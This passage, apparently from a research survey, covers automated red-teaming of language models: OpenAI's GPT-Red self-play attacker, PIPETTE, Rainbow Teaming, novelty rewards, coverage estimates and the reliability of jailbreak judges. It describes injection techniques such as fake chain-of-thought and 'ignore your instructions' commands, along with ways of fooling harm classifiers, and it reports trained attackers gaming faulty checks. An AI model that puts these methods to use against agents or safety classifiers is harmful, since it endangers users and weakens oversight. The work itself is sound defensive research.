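The threat model lets GPT-Red change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. For example, when the target searches the web, GPT-Red can replace one result, and when the target is making slides, it can alter a market report the user has downloaded. It can't change privileged material, such as the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Its goals include getting the target to send simulated private data to an outsider, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

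GPT-Red is usually given the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can try attacks on the target a limited number of times, without access to the target's weights. After a trial it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, and often the token log-likelihoods, which measure how much probability the target assigned to each piece of text. These can show that a failed attack nearly succeeded. Someone who plants text on a web page would rarely learn so much, so the results apply better to well-informed attackers than to casual ones.

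### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

An attacker that practises on a few scenarios will learn the quirks of those scenarios. Wallace and colleagues created a much wider range of scenarios by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models. For example, if an agent has to find a date in a user's email, the converted task pauses when the agent opens a message, lets GPT-Red edit the body and then lets the agent continue. The same method works for websites, calendar entries, files in a coding project and the output of almost any outside tool. Each new kind of task that OpenAI adds also gives the attacker a new setting to practise in.

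Some environments require GPT-Red to submit a picture, such as a banner advertisement in a screenshot or a scanned receipt. It makes these with an image generator. A picture that replaces a document the target needs must preserve the facts in that document, so that the user's task is still possible.

For direct injections, the target has a rule from a higher authority, such as never revealing a PIN, and GPT-Red writes a lower-authority message to try to make the target break it. A short program can often check whether the target broke the rule. A smaller set of environments covers jailbreaks, some over several turns. In one type, an innocent conversation about fixing software gradually moves towards writing malware.

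### Practice before the final attack

GPT-Red works in a terminal, where it writes its attack to a file. It then calls a tool that inserts the attack in the permitted place, runs the target and returns the result, often with a judge's comments. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again until it accepts the result or runs out of time. It can also write code that generates and tests many versions without filling its limited working memory.

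In one example, the target had to pick out the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a program that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions produced a wrong answer every time, and the fifth did so only once. Repeating each version guards against lucky successes, which Best-of-N jailbreaking often produced.

To test whether this feedback helps, Wallace and colleagues had an attacker write $N$ attacks either independently or in sequence, where it saw the result of each attack before writing the next. The problems came from IH-Challenge, a collection of direct injection tests, and each counted as broken if at least one attack worked. More queries helped in both cases, but sequential attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

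PAIR, by contrast, had gained little from long runs of rewriting. The newer attacker may make better use of feedback, but the two tests also used different tasks and different ways of querying the target. The attacker in OpenAI's comparison was an internal model without refusal training, not GPT-Red. It followed prompts and didn't learn during the test, so the result supports the querying method but doesn't measure the effect of training.

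### A round of self-play

GPT-Red trains against several target models, which learn at the same time. Wallace and colleagues describe each iteration in seven steps:

1. The training program selects a task, the files available at the start and one of the targets.
2. It chooses a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and gives GPT-Red a goal and the permitted information.
3. GPT-Red practises on the target and submits a final attack. The program discards the practice runs.
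4. Automatic checks examine the attack and the environment. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the target continue from that point.
6. It calculates a reward for each model.
7. It uses these rewards to update the attacker and the target.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. GPT-Red earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The target has to resist the attack and also finish the user's original task. He and colleagues use a reward of the same kind and write it as

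$$r_{\text{target}} = u(1-a),$$

where $u$ is 1 if the target completes the user's task and $a$ is 1 if the attack succeeds. A target that stops work as soon as a web page looks suspicious blocks the attack but gets no reward. Both models then score 0, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the safety proof from Liu and colleagues' simpler game doesn't carry over.

In the jailbreak environments, a judge gives a graded score for how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score, and the target is trained to lower it.

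### Rejecting invalid attacks

An attacker trained this hard will find loopholes in the rules. For example, it might change the format of a search tool's output when a real adversary could change only the text of one page. Short programs and language models check GPT-Red's attacks for such violations, and some tasks also limit an attack's length. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues reject messages that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a translation, because a user would learn nothing new from the answer. They also reject messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

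This second filter partly serves the same purpose as the drift penalty in the formula above. Wallace and colleagues don't name their reinforcement-learning algorithm or say whether they used such a penalty, but they did mix in some of OpenAI's standard training tasks to preserve other abilities, such as following instructions and honesty.

They judged the checks highly effective after looking through examples, but they don't report how often the checks fail. Some loopholes remained in the related experiments. In one case, the target was instructed not to use symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their trained attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this, so some rewarded "successes" came from faults in the test.

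### What self-play added

The main self-play experiments used a smaller setup, with the internal attacker from the querying test and a small model from the GPT-5 series as the target. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell. Wallace and colleagues matched the falls to times when the target had learned to resist a strategy, after which the attacker switched to another.

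They then compared self-play with two attackers that didn't learn, only one of which could practise on the target. They trained a target against each attacker and measured each target's resistance to direct injections it hadn't seen. The target from self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is the clearest evidence that training the attacker helps a developer, because the untrained attacker that could practise on the target also had feedback.

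Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker drops a strategy once the target can resist it, and the target later loses that resistance. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models during training and tested attackers from each stage against targets from other stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the saved targets, early and late, so they hadn't just adapted to their latest opponent.

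Wallace and colleagues report, without showing the data, that attackers trained on a fixed target did well mainly against that target. Liu and colleagues saw a similar narrowing. Self-play with a single target didn't fully solve the problem, and the OpenAI team had to add more targets to keep the attacks varied.

### GPT-Red at full scale

Wallace and colleagues trained the final version from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, using all the environments described above. The targets included the company's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. Training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model. The team calls it the largest documented safety training run, but gives no absolute figure for the compute.

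GPT-Red then attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. It could choose which scenario to work on next and apply lessons from one to another. GPT-5.5, prompted to attack but not trained for it, had the same tools. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and measured how its successes increased with the amount of text it generated. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the hard ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress. GPT-Red also needed fewer tokens, according to OpenAI's announcement.

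This comparison is a fairly direct test of training because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, though some of the gap may exist because production models tend to avoid writing attacks. The test was also small, with ten scenarios and three runs, and the target was one of OpenAI's less capable models. In a separate set of injection scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of practice queries, and it tended to make more queries. It also beat the human attackers in those scenarios, and it manipulated a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office.

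Early in training, the attacks were simple commands for the target to ignore its instructions. Later attacks included a class that the team calls "fake chain-of-thought". Many recent models reason in private notes before they act. In these attacks, a document or message imitates such notes, and the target continues as if it had written them itself. This exploits the shared channel for instructions and data that NIST described. OpenAI reports success rates reaching about 95 per cent or more on GPT-5.1 and below 10 per cent on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Another research group independently found the same class at about the same time, so for this discovery, at least, OpenAI isn't the only source.

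Most of the other evidence relies on models and tests internal to OpenAI, including GPT-Red, the converted tasks, the ten theft scenarios and the attacker used in the smaller experiments. The team also presents many results as curves without printed values. The experiments on querying and self-play isolate the effect of one ingredient at a time in the smaller setup, but they don't show how much of GPT-Red's final strength came from extra computing, the range of environments or the number of targets. An outside group could repeat the method, but it would need a comparable model and budget to check the main claim about scale.

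Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so its results on prompt injection are weak evidence of skill in those areas. They don't claim that it is generally better than human testers, because people may invent scenarios or kinds of attack that it never produces.

### From successful attacks to a stronger target

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to make its products harder to attack. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6, which hadn't been one of GPT-Red's opponents during self-play. OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way for several earlier models. This approach assumes that a more successful attacker provides better training material.

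He and colleagues tested that assumption with models that anyone can download. They ran two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and their own, PIPETTE. Each attacker trained against a fixed target on 560 combinations of a user's task and an injected one. The researchers then used all the successful attacks to train the target in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with the reward $u(1-a)$. The other was supervised training, in which the target learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack.

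They tested the trained targets on 40 combinations from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, using three unfamiliar kinds of attack. One replayed fixed texts, and the other two adapted to the target over up to 250 tries. The last two columns of the table give the success rate of whichever kind did best.

| Target and attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks saved | Success after reinforcement learning | Success after supervised training |
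|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many of Qwen's training tasks as RL-Hammer's, yet reinforcement learning on them left Qwen much easier to break than reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks. He et al. suspect that PISmith was applying a few strategies to more and more tasks. PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for successes that earlier strategies don't explain, and training on the attacks it collected produced the most robust target in every comparison.

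Each of the 40 test cases is worth 2.5 percentage points. PISmith's disadvantage on Qwen after reinforcement learning is eight cases, but the other three differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two cases each, and one of them favours PISmith. The results show that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training material, but not that it usually makes the material worse. PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent, though its collections were also the largest. He and colleagues don't claim that variety is the whole explanation.

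The asymmetric reward also had a weakness in the same experiments. Although the target earned nothing unless it finished the user's task, Llama's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 40 to 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks. Supervised training reduced it to 15 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that a single score for a long series of actions gives too little guidance. A target that obeys the attacker and one that gives up halfway both receive 0, although they need different corrections.

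Their remedy scores each token. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so the program can ask how likely the target would be to write a given token $t$ under two opposite instructions:

$$r_{\text{token}} = \log\frac{P(t\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(t\mid\text{told to obey it})}.$$

Training encourages tokens with a positive value because they fit a target that is ignoring the attack. The target never sees these instructions when it writes its answer. With this reward and some training in checking tool output for stray instructions, both models did slightly better on ordinary tasks than before any safety training. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, but outsiders can't examine that model or its tests in the same way.

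PIPETTE makes a single pass: the attacker trains against the original target, and then the target trains on the saved attacks. He and colleagues point out that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the target has changed. A second pass might also be hard to start, because the improved target resists so many attacks that a new attacker would rarely earn a reward. Self-play may avoid this by letting both models improve gradually, and training against several targets, as GPT-Red does, makes it more likely that the attacker can beat at least one. Neither team compared self-play with a single pass that rewards variety and uses the same amount of computing, so it isn't clear which would give a developer more robustness for the same budget.

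## Keeping the attacks varied and measuring coverage

An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by finding a second way to succeed. If one strategy breaks a target 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the attacker gets the most reward by always using the first, although a developer would want to know about both.

The drift penalty only slows this collapse. With the training objective from the previous section, the highest-scoring attacker writes each attack $x$ with a probability proportional to

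$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid g)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is the attack's average reward. Suppose the original model was equally likely to use either strategy. If the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the best attacker uses the stronger strategy about 2.7 times as often. If $\beta$ is 0.02, it does so about 148 times as often. A heavier penalty preserves variety by keeping the attacker close to a model that hasn't learned to attack.

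In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several weights and found none that made the attacks both varied and effective. They also point out that the objective gives the same reward for a new attack as for a repeated one. Even an attacker that still chooses at random can therefore keep choosing from the same few attacks.

### Rewarding novelty

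Hong and colleagues added rewards for novelty, an idea from research on agents that learn by exploring unfamiliar situations. Their attacker tries to maximise the average of

$$R(y) - \beta\,(\text{drift penalty}) - \lambda_E\log\pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x).$$

$R(y)$ is a classifier's toxicity score for the target's reply, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The logarithm is an entropy bonus, which encourages the attacker to choose more randomly. $B_{\text{words}}$ falls as the attack's wording overlaps more with earlier attacks, measured by Self-BLEU as in Perez and colleagues' work. $B_{\text{meaning}}$ is the negative sum of the similarities between the new attack's embedding and those of all earlier attacks. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists.

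The attacker was GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. When the target was another GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the novelty rewards produced much more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning and about as many toxic replies. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the attacks were more varied and also produced more toxic replies, perhaps because successful attacks were harder to find and exploration helped. Just making the attacker's choices more random was less effective, and the entropy bonus on its own didn't reduce the overlap in wording.

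The same small attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama 2, which had scored zero on an earlier toxicity test. However, the examples in Hong and colleagues' main paper look like classifier mistakes. In one, Llama 2 denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gives a 51 per cent probability of toxicity. In another, the model denies that a child can do anything for a parent, and the probability is 85 per cent. Both answers are bad, but neither is toxic. Novelty rewards can lead an attacker to find many different ways of triggering classifier errors.

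Because $B_{\text{meaning}}$ sums similarities, it can also rate a much-repeated attack as more novel than a new one. Suppose that after 10,000 attacks, a typical new attack has an average similarity of 0.5 to the earlier ones, for a total of 5,000. One unusual attack averages 0.2, for a total of 2,000. Each exact repeat of the unusual attack adds only 1 to its total, so after a thousand repeats its total is 3,000, and it still counts as more novel than the typical attack. This may help explain why *DiveR-CT* (2024), which describes another method for training varied attackers, reports that such rewards increase variety at first but work less well as training continues.

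The weights on the novelty rewards also need careful tuning. These rewards are added to the reward for success, so an attacker can earn them with unusual attacks that fail. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights may depend on the model and the task.

### An archive with a cell for each kind of attack

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, decided in advance which kinds of variety they wanted. Their program keeps a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The search needs no training and repeats these steps:

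1. The program picks an attack at random from the grid, and a different cell to fill. It favours cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the attack, first for the new cell's harm category and then for its style.
3. The program discards the new version if its wording is too close to the original's.
4. The target answers the new version.
5. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the attack already in the cell. The more harmful answer wins, and the program keeps the attack that produced it.

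The judge votes several times, with the answers in both orders, because models can favour whichever comes first. Comparing answers also lets the search continue when an attack would already have the top score on a fixed scale.

An attack on one subject often needs only small changes to work on another. The program succeeded less often when Samvelyan and colleagues stopped it from using earlier attacks, or from moving them between cells. After 2,000 rounds of the full method, GPT-4 classified about 92 per cent of the attacks in the grid as successful against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

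"Rainbow Teaming" also compares its method with PAIR on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, using the same model to write the attacks. By one classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 goals with 1,000 prompts, and PAIR succeeded on 11 with 2,000. By JailbreakBench's own classifier, the figures were 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming did better by both classifiers, but its apparent coverage depended heavily on which one was used.

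A full grid can also hide mode collapse. Without the wording check in step 3, the success rate rose to 99 per cent, but the average wording overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means the most overlap. The program had copied nearly identical prompts into many cells, which was possible because one prompt can fit several categories. The program also doesn't check that each attack has the style it asked for.

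Samvelyan and colleagues then trained the small Llama 2 model on attacks from 12 grids and tested it on three others, which also came from searches against the original model. The attacks' success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. But when the researchers ran a new search against the trained model, 39 per cent of the attacks it found succeeded. The 12 training grids represented the three test grids well, but they didn't cover everything the same method could find. The search also can't add a harm or style that its designers left out of the grid.

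### Separate goals and rewards for different tactics

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also separated the choice of goal from the search for an attack, but they had a language model write the goals. The model can invent goals from a few examples or extract them from human attacks in an existing dataset. The goals only have to be varied, which is easy for a language model, and don't have to come with working attacks.

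Each goal has its own test. For a prompt injection, the goal might be to make an assistant urge the user to exercise every day. A judge model answers "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and the attacker's reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes". For harmful requests, the reward is the average of this probability and the score from a general moderation classifier, so an attacker that always produces the same kind of harmful answer loses half the available reward on most goals. The attacker also earns a reward for staying close to an example attack written for the goal.

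This made the attacks varied by the usual measures, but Beutel and colleagues noticed that the attacker was still applying a small set of tactics to many subjects. They therefore had it write a series of attacks, let it see the earlier ones, and rewarded it for succeeding in a new way. They also designed the measure of difference to focus on style and tactics, so that a change of subject would count for less. They report that the attacks were highly effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier methods.

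### Training against many targets

Making repeated attacks fail also discourages repetition. Self-play does this by improving the target, and adding targets with different strengths makes it less likely that a single attack will work on all of them.

To test whether GPT-Red adapted to each target, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed targets. They then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, and the team concluded that GPT-Red had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

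Differences in how well the targets resist attacks overall could explain part of this pattern. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, attacks found on Llama 2 worked 64 per cent of the time on Mistral, a weaker target, while attacks found on Mistral worked only 1 per cent of the time on Llama 2. The Mistral attacks may have failed because they were weak rather than because they were specific to Mistral. Two attacks can also use the same strategy and work on different targets only because of their wording. The nine-target experiment is good evidence that GPT-Red doesn't rely on one universal attack, but it doesn't show how many strategies GPT-Red can use.

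### Rewarding new strategies instead of new wording

An attacker model rewarded for different wording can earn the reward with superficial changes. The developers of RL-Hammer, one of the methods that He and colleagues tested, found that their attacker did this by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start. Comparing embeddings of whole attacks can also mislead, because details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison. He and colleagues designed PIPETTE to compare the methods behind the attacks instead.

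When an attack succeeds, a language model identifies each strategy in it and explains how the strategy redirects the target, leaving out the details of the task. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is finished and then introduce a new one, and another is to present the attacker's request as an item on the user's to-do list. The program converts each explanation into an embedding and builds a dictionary of strategies from the embeddings.

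To judge a new attack, the program tries to reconstruct the embedding of its explanation, $e$, from a few dictionary entries. It chooses the weights $\gamma$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert e-D\gamma\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary entries. The left-hand term measures the error in the reconstruction, and the right-hand term pushes most of the weights to zero. A grader model then reads descriptions of the entries with the largest weights and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack. The program converts the rating into a score $E$ from 0 to 1 and calculates the reward

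$$r_{\text{coverage}} = a(1-E),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a rating of 5 earns no coverage reward, and one with a rating of 2 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns none, however unusual it is. The program regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

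He and colleagues used the same score to look for mode collapse in the other methods. They built dictionaries from each method's successful attacks at different stages of training and measured how well each dictionary explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate collection. If a method kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or declined, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

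This supports their explanation for why more successful attacks didn't always produce a more robust target. But ChatInject attacks all imitate a chat's special formatting, so they are a narrow sample of what an attacker might try. He and colleagues also haven't checked the grader against human ratings. An attacker could learn to write familiar attacks so that the grader mistakes them for new ones, much as earlier attackers exploited measures of wording.

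### How one weakness can look like many

Suppose the homework tutor accepts any user's claim to be a teacher. An attacker that has found only this weakness can still score well on all the common measures of variety.

| Measure | What it captures | How the attacker can score well with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of wording | How many sequences of words the attacks share | Rephrase the claim each time |
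| Embedding distance | How different the attacks' overall meanings are | Ask for essays on volcanoes, then taxes, then *Hamlet* |
| Cells filled | How many combinations of category and style have a successful attack | Use the claim once in every cell |
| Distinct strategies | How many methods a person or model can tell apart | Claim to be a teacher, an examiner and a head teacher, and have the judge count three strategies |

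The average distance between attacks can also mislead. Suppose a set of 1,000 attacks contains 500 copies each of two unrelated prompts. If copies are 0 apart and unrelated prompts are 1 apart, the average is about 0.5. A set of 1,000 different attacks, all 0.4 apart, would score lower despite having more variety. The calculation should also leave out failed attacks. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning produced varied prompts, but few drew strongly toxic replies.

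Of these measures, a count of strategies comes closest to what a developer needs if people check how the judge groups them, but it doesn't show how many strategies remain to be found.

### Estimating what remains to be found

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, because a survey will miss some of the rare ones. *STADS* (2018) applied their methods to software testing, including fuzzing, which looks for faults in a program by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs and feeding them to it. One of these methods is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how testers use it to estimate the probability that the next input will reveal something new.

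If a tester has collected $n$ successful attacks, and $f_1$ strategies appear exactly once among them, the estimate is

$$P(\text{next success uses a new strategy}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose an attacker has produced 1,000 successes, and 20 strategies appear exactly once. The chance that its next success will use a new strategy is about 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. A success picked at random from the 1,000 has a 2 per cent chance of using a strategy that none of the other 999 use, and the next success should be about as likely to differ from those before it.

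The 2 per cent applies to successes, so if one attempt in ten succeeds, only about one attempt in 500 produces a new strategy. It also doesn't measure how many strategies there are, because the other 98 per cent of successes could represent three strategies or three hundred.

The estimate can be quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

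$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 successes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 16 percentage points, so the true chance is only guaranteed to be below roughly 18 per cent. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 successes. Because the formula has to hold for every possible mix of common and rare strategies, the actual error will usually be much smaller.

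The result also depends on what counts as a new strategy. If a stricter reviewer decides that 15 of the 20 rare strategies are variants of common ones, the estimate falls to 0.5 per cent. If the reviewer treats every change of wording as a new strategy, nearly all the successes will look unique and the estimate will approach 100 per cent. A fuzzer can record exactly which parts of a program an input causes to run, but red teamers have no equally objective way to tell strategies apart.

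*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure. The limit stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing once it is low enough. The method depends on a rule for deciding whether two failures match, which can use embeddings, and it can handle conversations with several failures. In simulations that used these features, the limit held at least 95 per cent of the time, as intended.

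Testers may also care about strategies they have seen too rarely. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning to situations that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in a machine-learning system's data. A red team could use the same idea to estimate how often an attacker will use strategies for which the developer has too few examples to train on.

All these estimates assume that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. The simple formula requires independent samples from an unchanging attacker, against the same target and with the same mix of goals. It doesn't apply directly to attacks saved during training, when the attacker was still learning, or to a series in which each attack responds to the last. A tester could meet the requirement by freezing the trained attacker and starting a separate run for each sample.

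Even then, a low estimate could be a sign of mode collapse. If an attacker uses one strategy for all 1,000 successes, no strategy appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. This is correct for that attacker, which will almost certainly use the same strategy next time. But if the attacker only writes in English, the estimate won't reflect the fact that the tutor will write any essay for a pupil who asks in Welsh.

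## Deciding what counts as a success

All these estimates depend on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. If the judge is inaccurate, the attacker can learn to produce attacks that don't work but are still counted as successes.

### Programs, classifiers, prompted models and people

The simplest judge is a short program that checks what the target did. If the goal is to delete a directory or reveal a PIN, the program can look for the directory or search the reply for the number. Such checks suit prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants a specific action. They take little compute and are consistent, and a person can read the program to find its mistakes.

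Programs are less reliable at judging whether an attack succeeded when the answer depends on what the reply means. Some early jailbreak studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a success. By that standard, an attempt to get an AI homework tutor to write an essay on *Hamlet* would count as a success even if the tutor only told a joke.

Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples to judge whether an attack succeeded. HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, takes a description of the forbidden behavior and the target's reply, then outputs yes or no for whether the reply shows that behavior. General moderation classifiers detect harmful language instead, so they can flag an offensive reply that doesn't help the attacker and miss a helpful one written in neutral language.

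A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions for grading. Developers can change the definition of success by rewriting the instructions, but doing so can also make the judge easier to manipulate. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the instructions and the choice of model.

Researchers usually test other judges against human judgments, but people also disagree with one another, as Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers did. Teams may also be asking different questions, such as whether the target tried to comply or whether its answer was useful.

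### Measuring judges against human labels

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined whether the answers that jailbreaks produce are useful. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43 per cent of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

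Their StrongREJECT judge has a language model decide whether the target refused, then rate how specific and convincing its answer was. The ratings run from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but is neither specific nor convincing. The team also trained a small classifier to reproduce these scores.

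Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies that four models gave to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers used the median rating. The table compares several judges' scores with those ratings on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge ranked the jailbreaks by effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and −1 means the reverse.

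| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
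| StrongREJECT, prompted model | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The phrase search tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks that prevent refusals also make a model less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. Counting non-refusals therefore favours attacks that make answers worse. Even a specific and convincing answer, however, may not help a real wrongdoer.

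These results come from older models, and the team that wrote the rubric also chose what the labellers should assess. A more recent comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), used labels from other teams. It tested six judges, five of which used the same underlying model, an "uncensored" version of Qwen that was less likely to refuse to grade harmful text.

JADES, which divides the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, performed best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of 400 replies in one dataset, compared with 89.5 per cent for StrongREJECT and 88.3 per cent for HarmBench. JADES's developers made that dataset, but JADES also came first, with 95.2 per cent agreement, on 330 replies collected by the developers of a rival judge.

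A judge can agree with most of the labels and still be poor at identifying successes. The second dataset had only 73 successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would have agreed with 78 per cent of the labels. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with 85.5 per cent, but only 64.7 per cent of the replies it flagged as successes were real ones.

A change of style can also mislead a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four trained classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful, and then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten replies the same labels as before, but HarmBench's classifier went from missing 6 of the 50 harmful replies to missing 18. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies, missed only one of the harmful ones, but it missed all 50 when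 the researchers placed harmless text before and after each reply.

### When most reported successes are false

Even an accurate judge can report mostly false successes if real ones are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 100,000 attempts, and 500 succeed. A judge that catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures would report 450 real successes and 1,990 false ones.

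| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Real failures | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

The judge classifies 98 per cent of all attempts correctly, but only about 18 per cent of the 2,440 attempts it labels as successes are real successes. The reported success rate is 2.44 per cent, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5 per cent.

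Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relationship. If $q$ is the true success rate, $c$ the share of successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

$$\text{reported rate} = cq+f(1-q).$$

A tester who knows $c$ and $f$ can in principle solve for $q$, but the answer is very sensitive to $f$ when successes are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 2.2 per cent of failures instead of 2 per cent, the same 2,440 reports imply about 270 real successes instead of 500.

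An overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how many reported successes are real. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 89 per cent detection accuracy for a judge that combines word rules with checks on meaning and behavior. If a judge were 89 per cent accurate on both successes and failures, only about 4 per cent of the successes it reported in the example above would be real.

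*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in actual attacks. Researchers ran five attack methods on four open models and used StrongREJECT's trained classifier to select apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. By those counts, only 22 per cent were harmful, although the paper swaps the two percentages. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored factual mistakes, so the low figure isn't due to an unusually strict definition of success.

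The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection of these replies, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. One of them, HarmBench's classifier, had an accuracy as low as 45 per cent on some replies from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 88.3 per cent in Mu's first dataset.

The choice of replies explains much of this difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removes the obvious refusals and leaves many replies that are likely to fool similar judges. The result doesn't show that judges are near chance on all replies, or how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. But it is a serious warning about reported successes, because the researchers checked only those replies.

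### Attackers that learn to fool the judge

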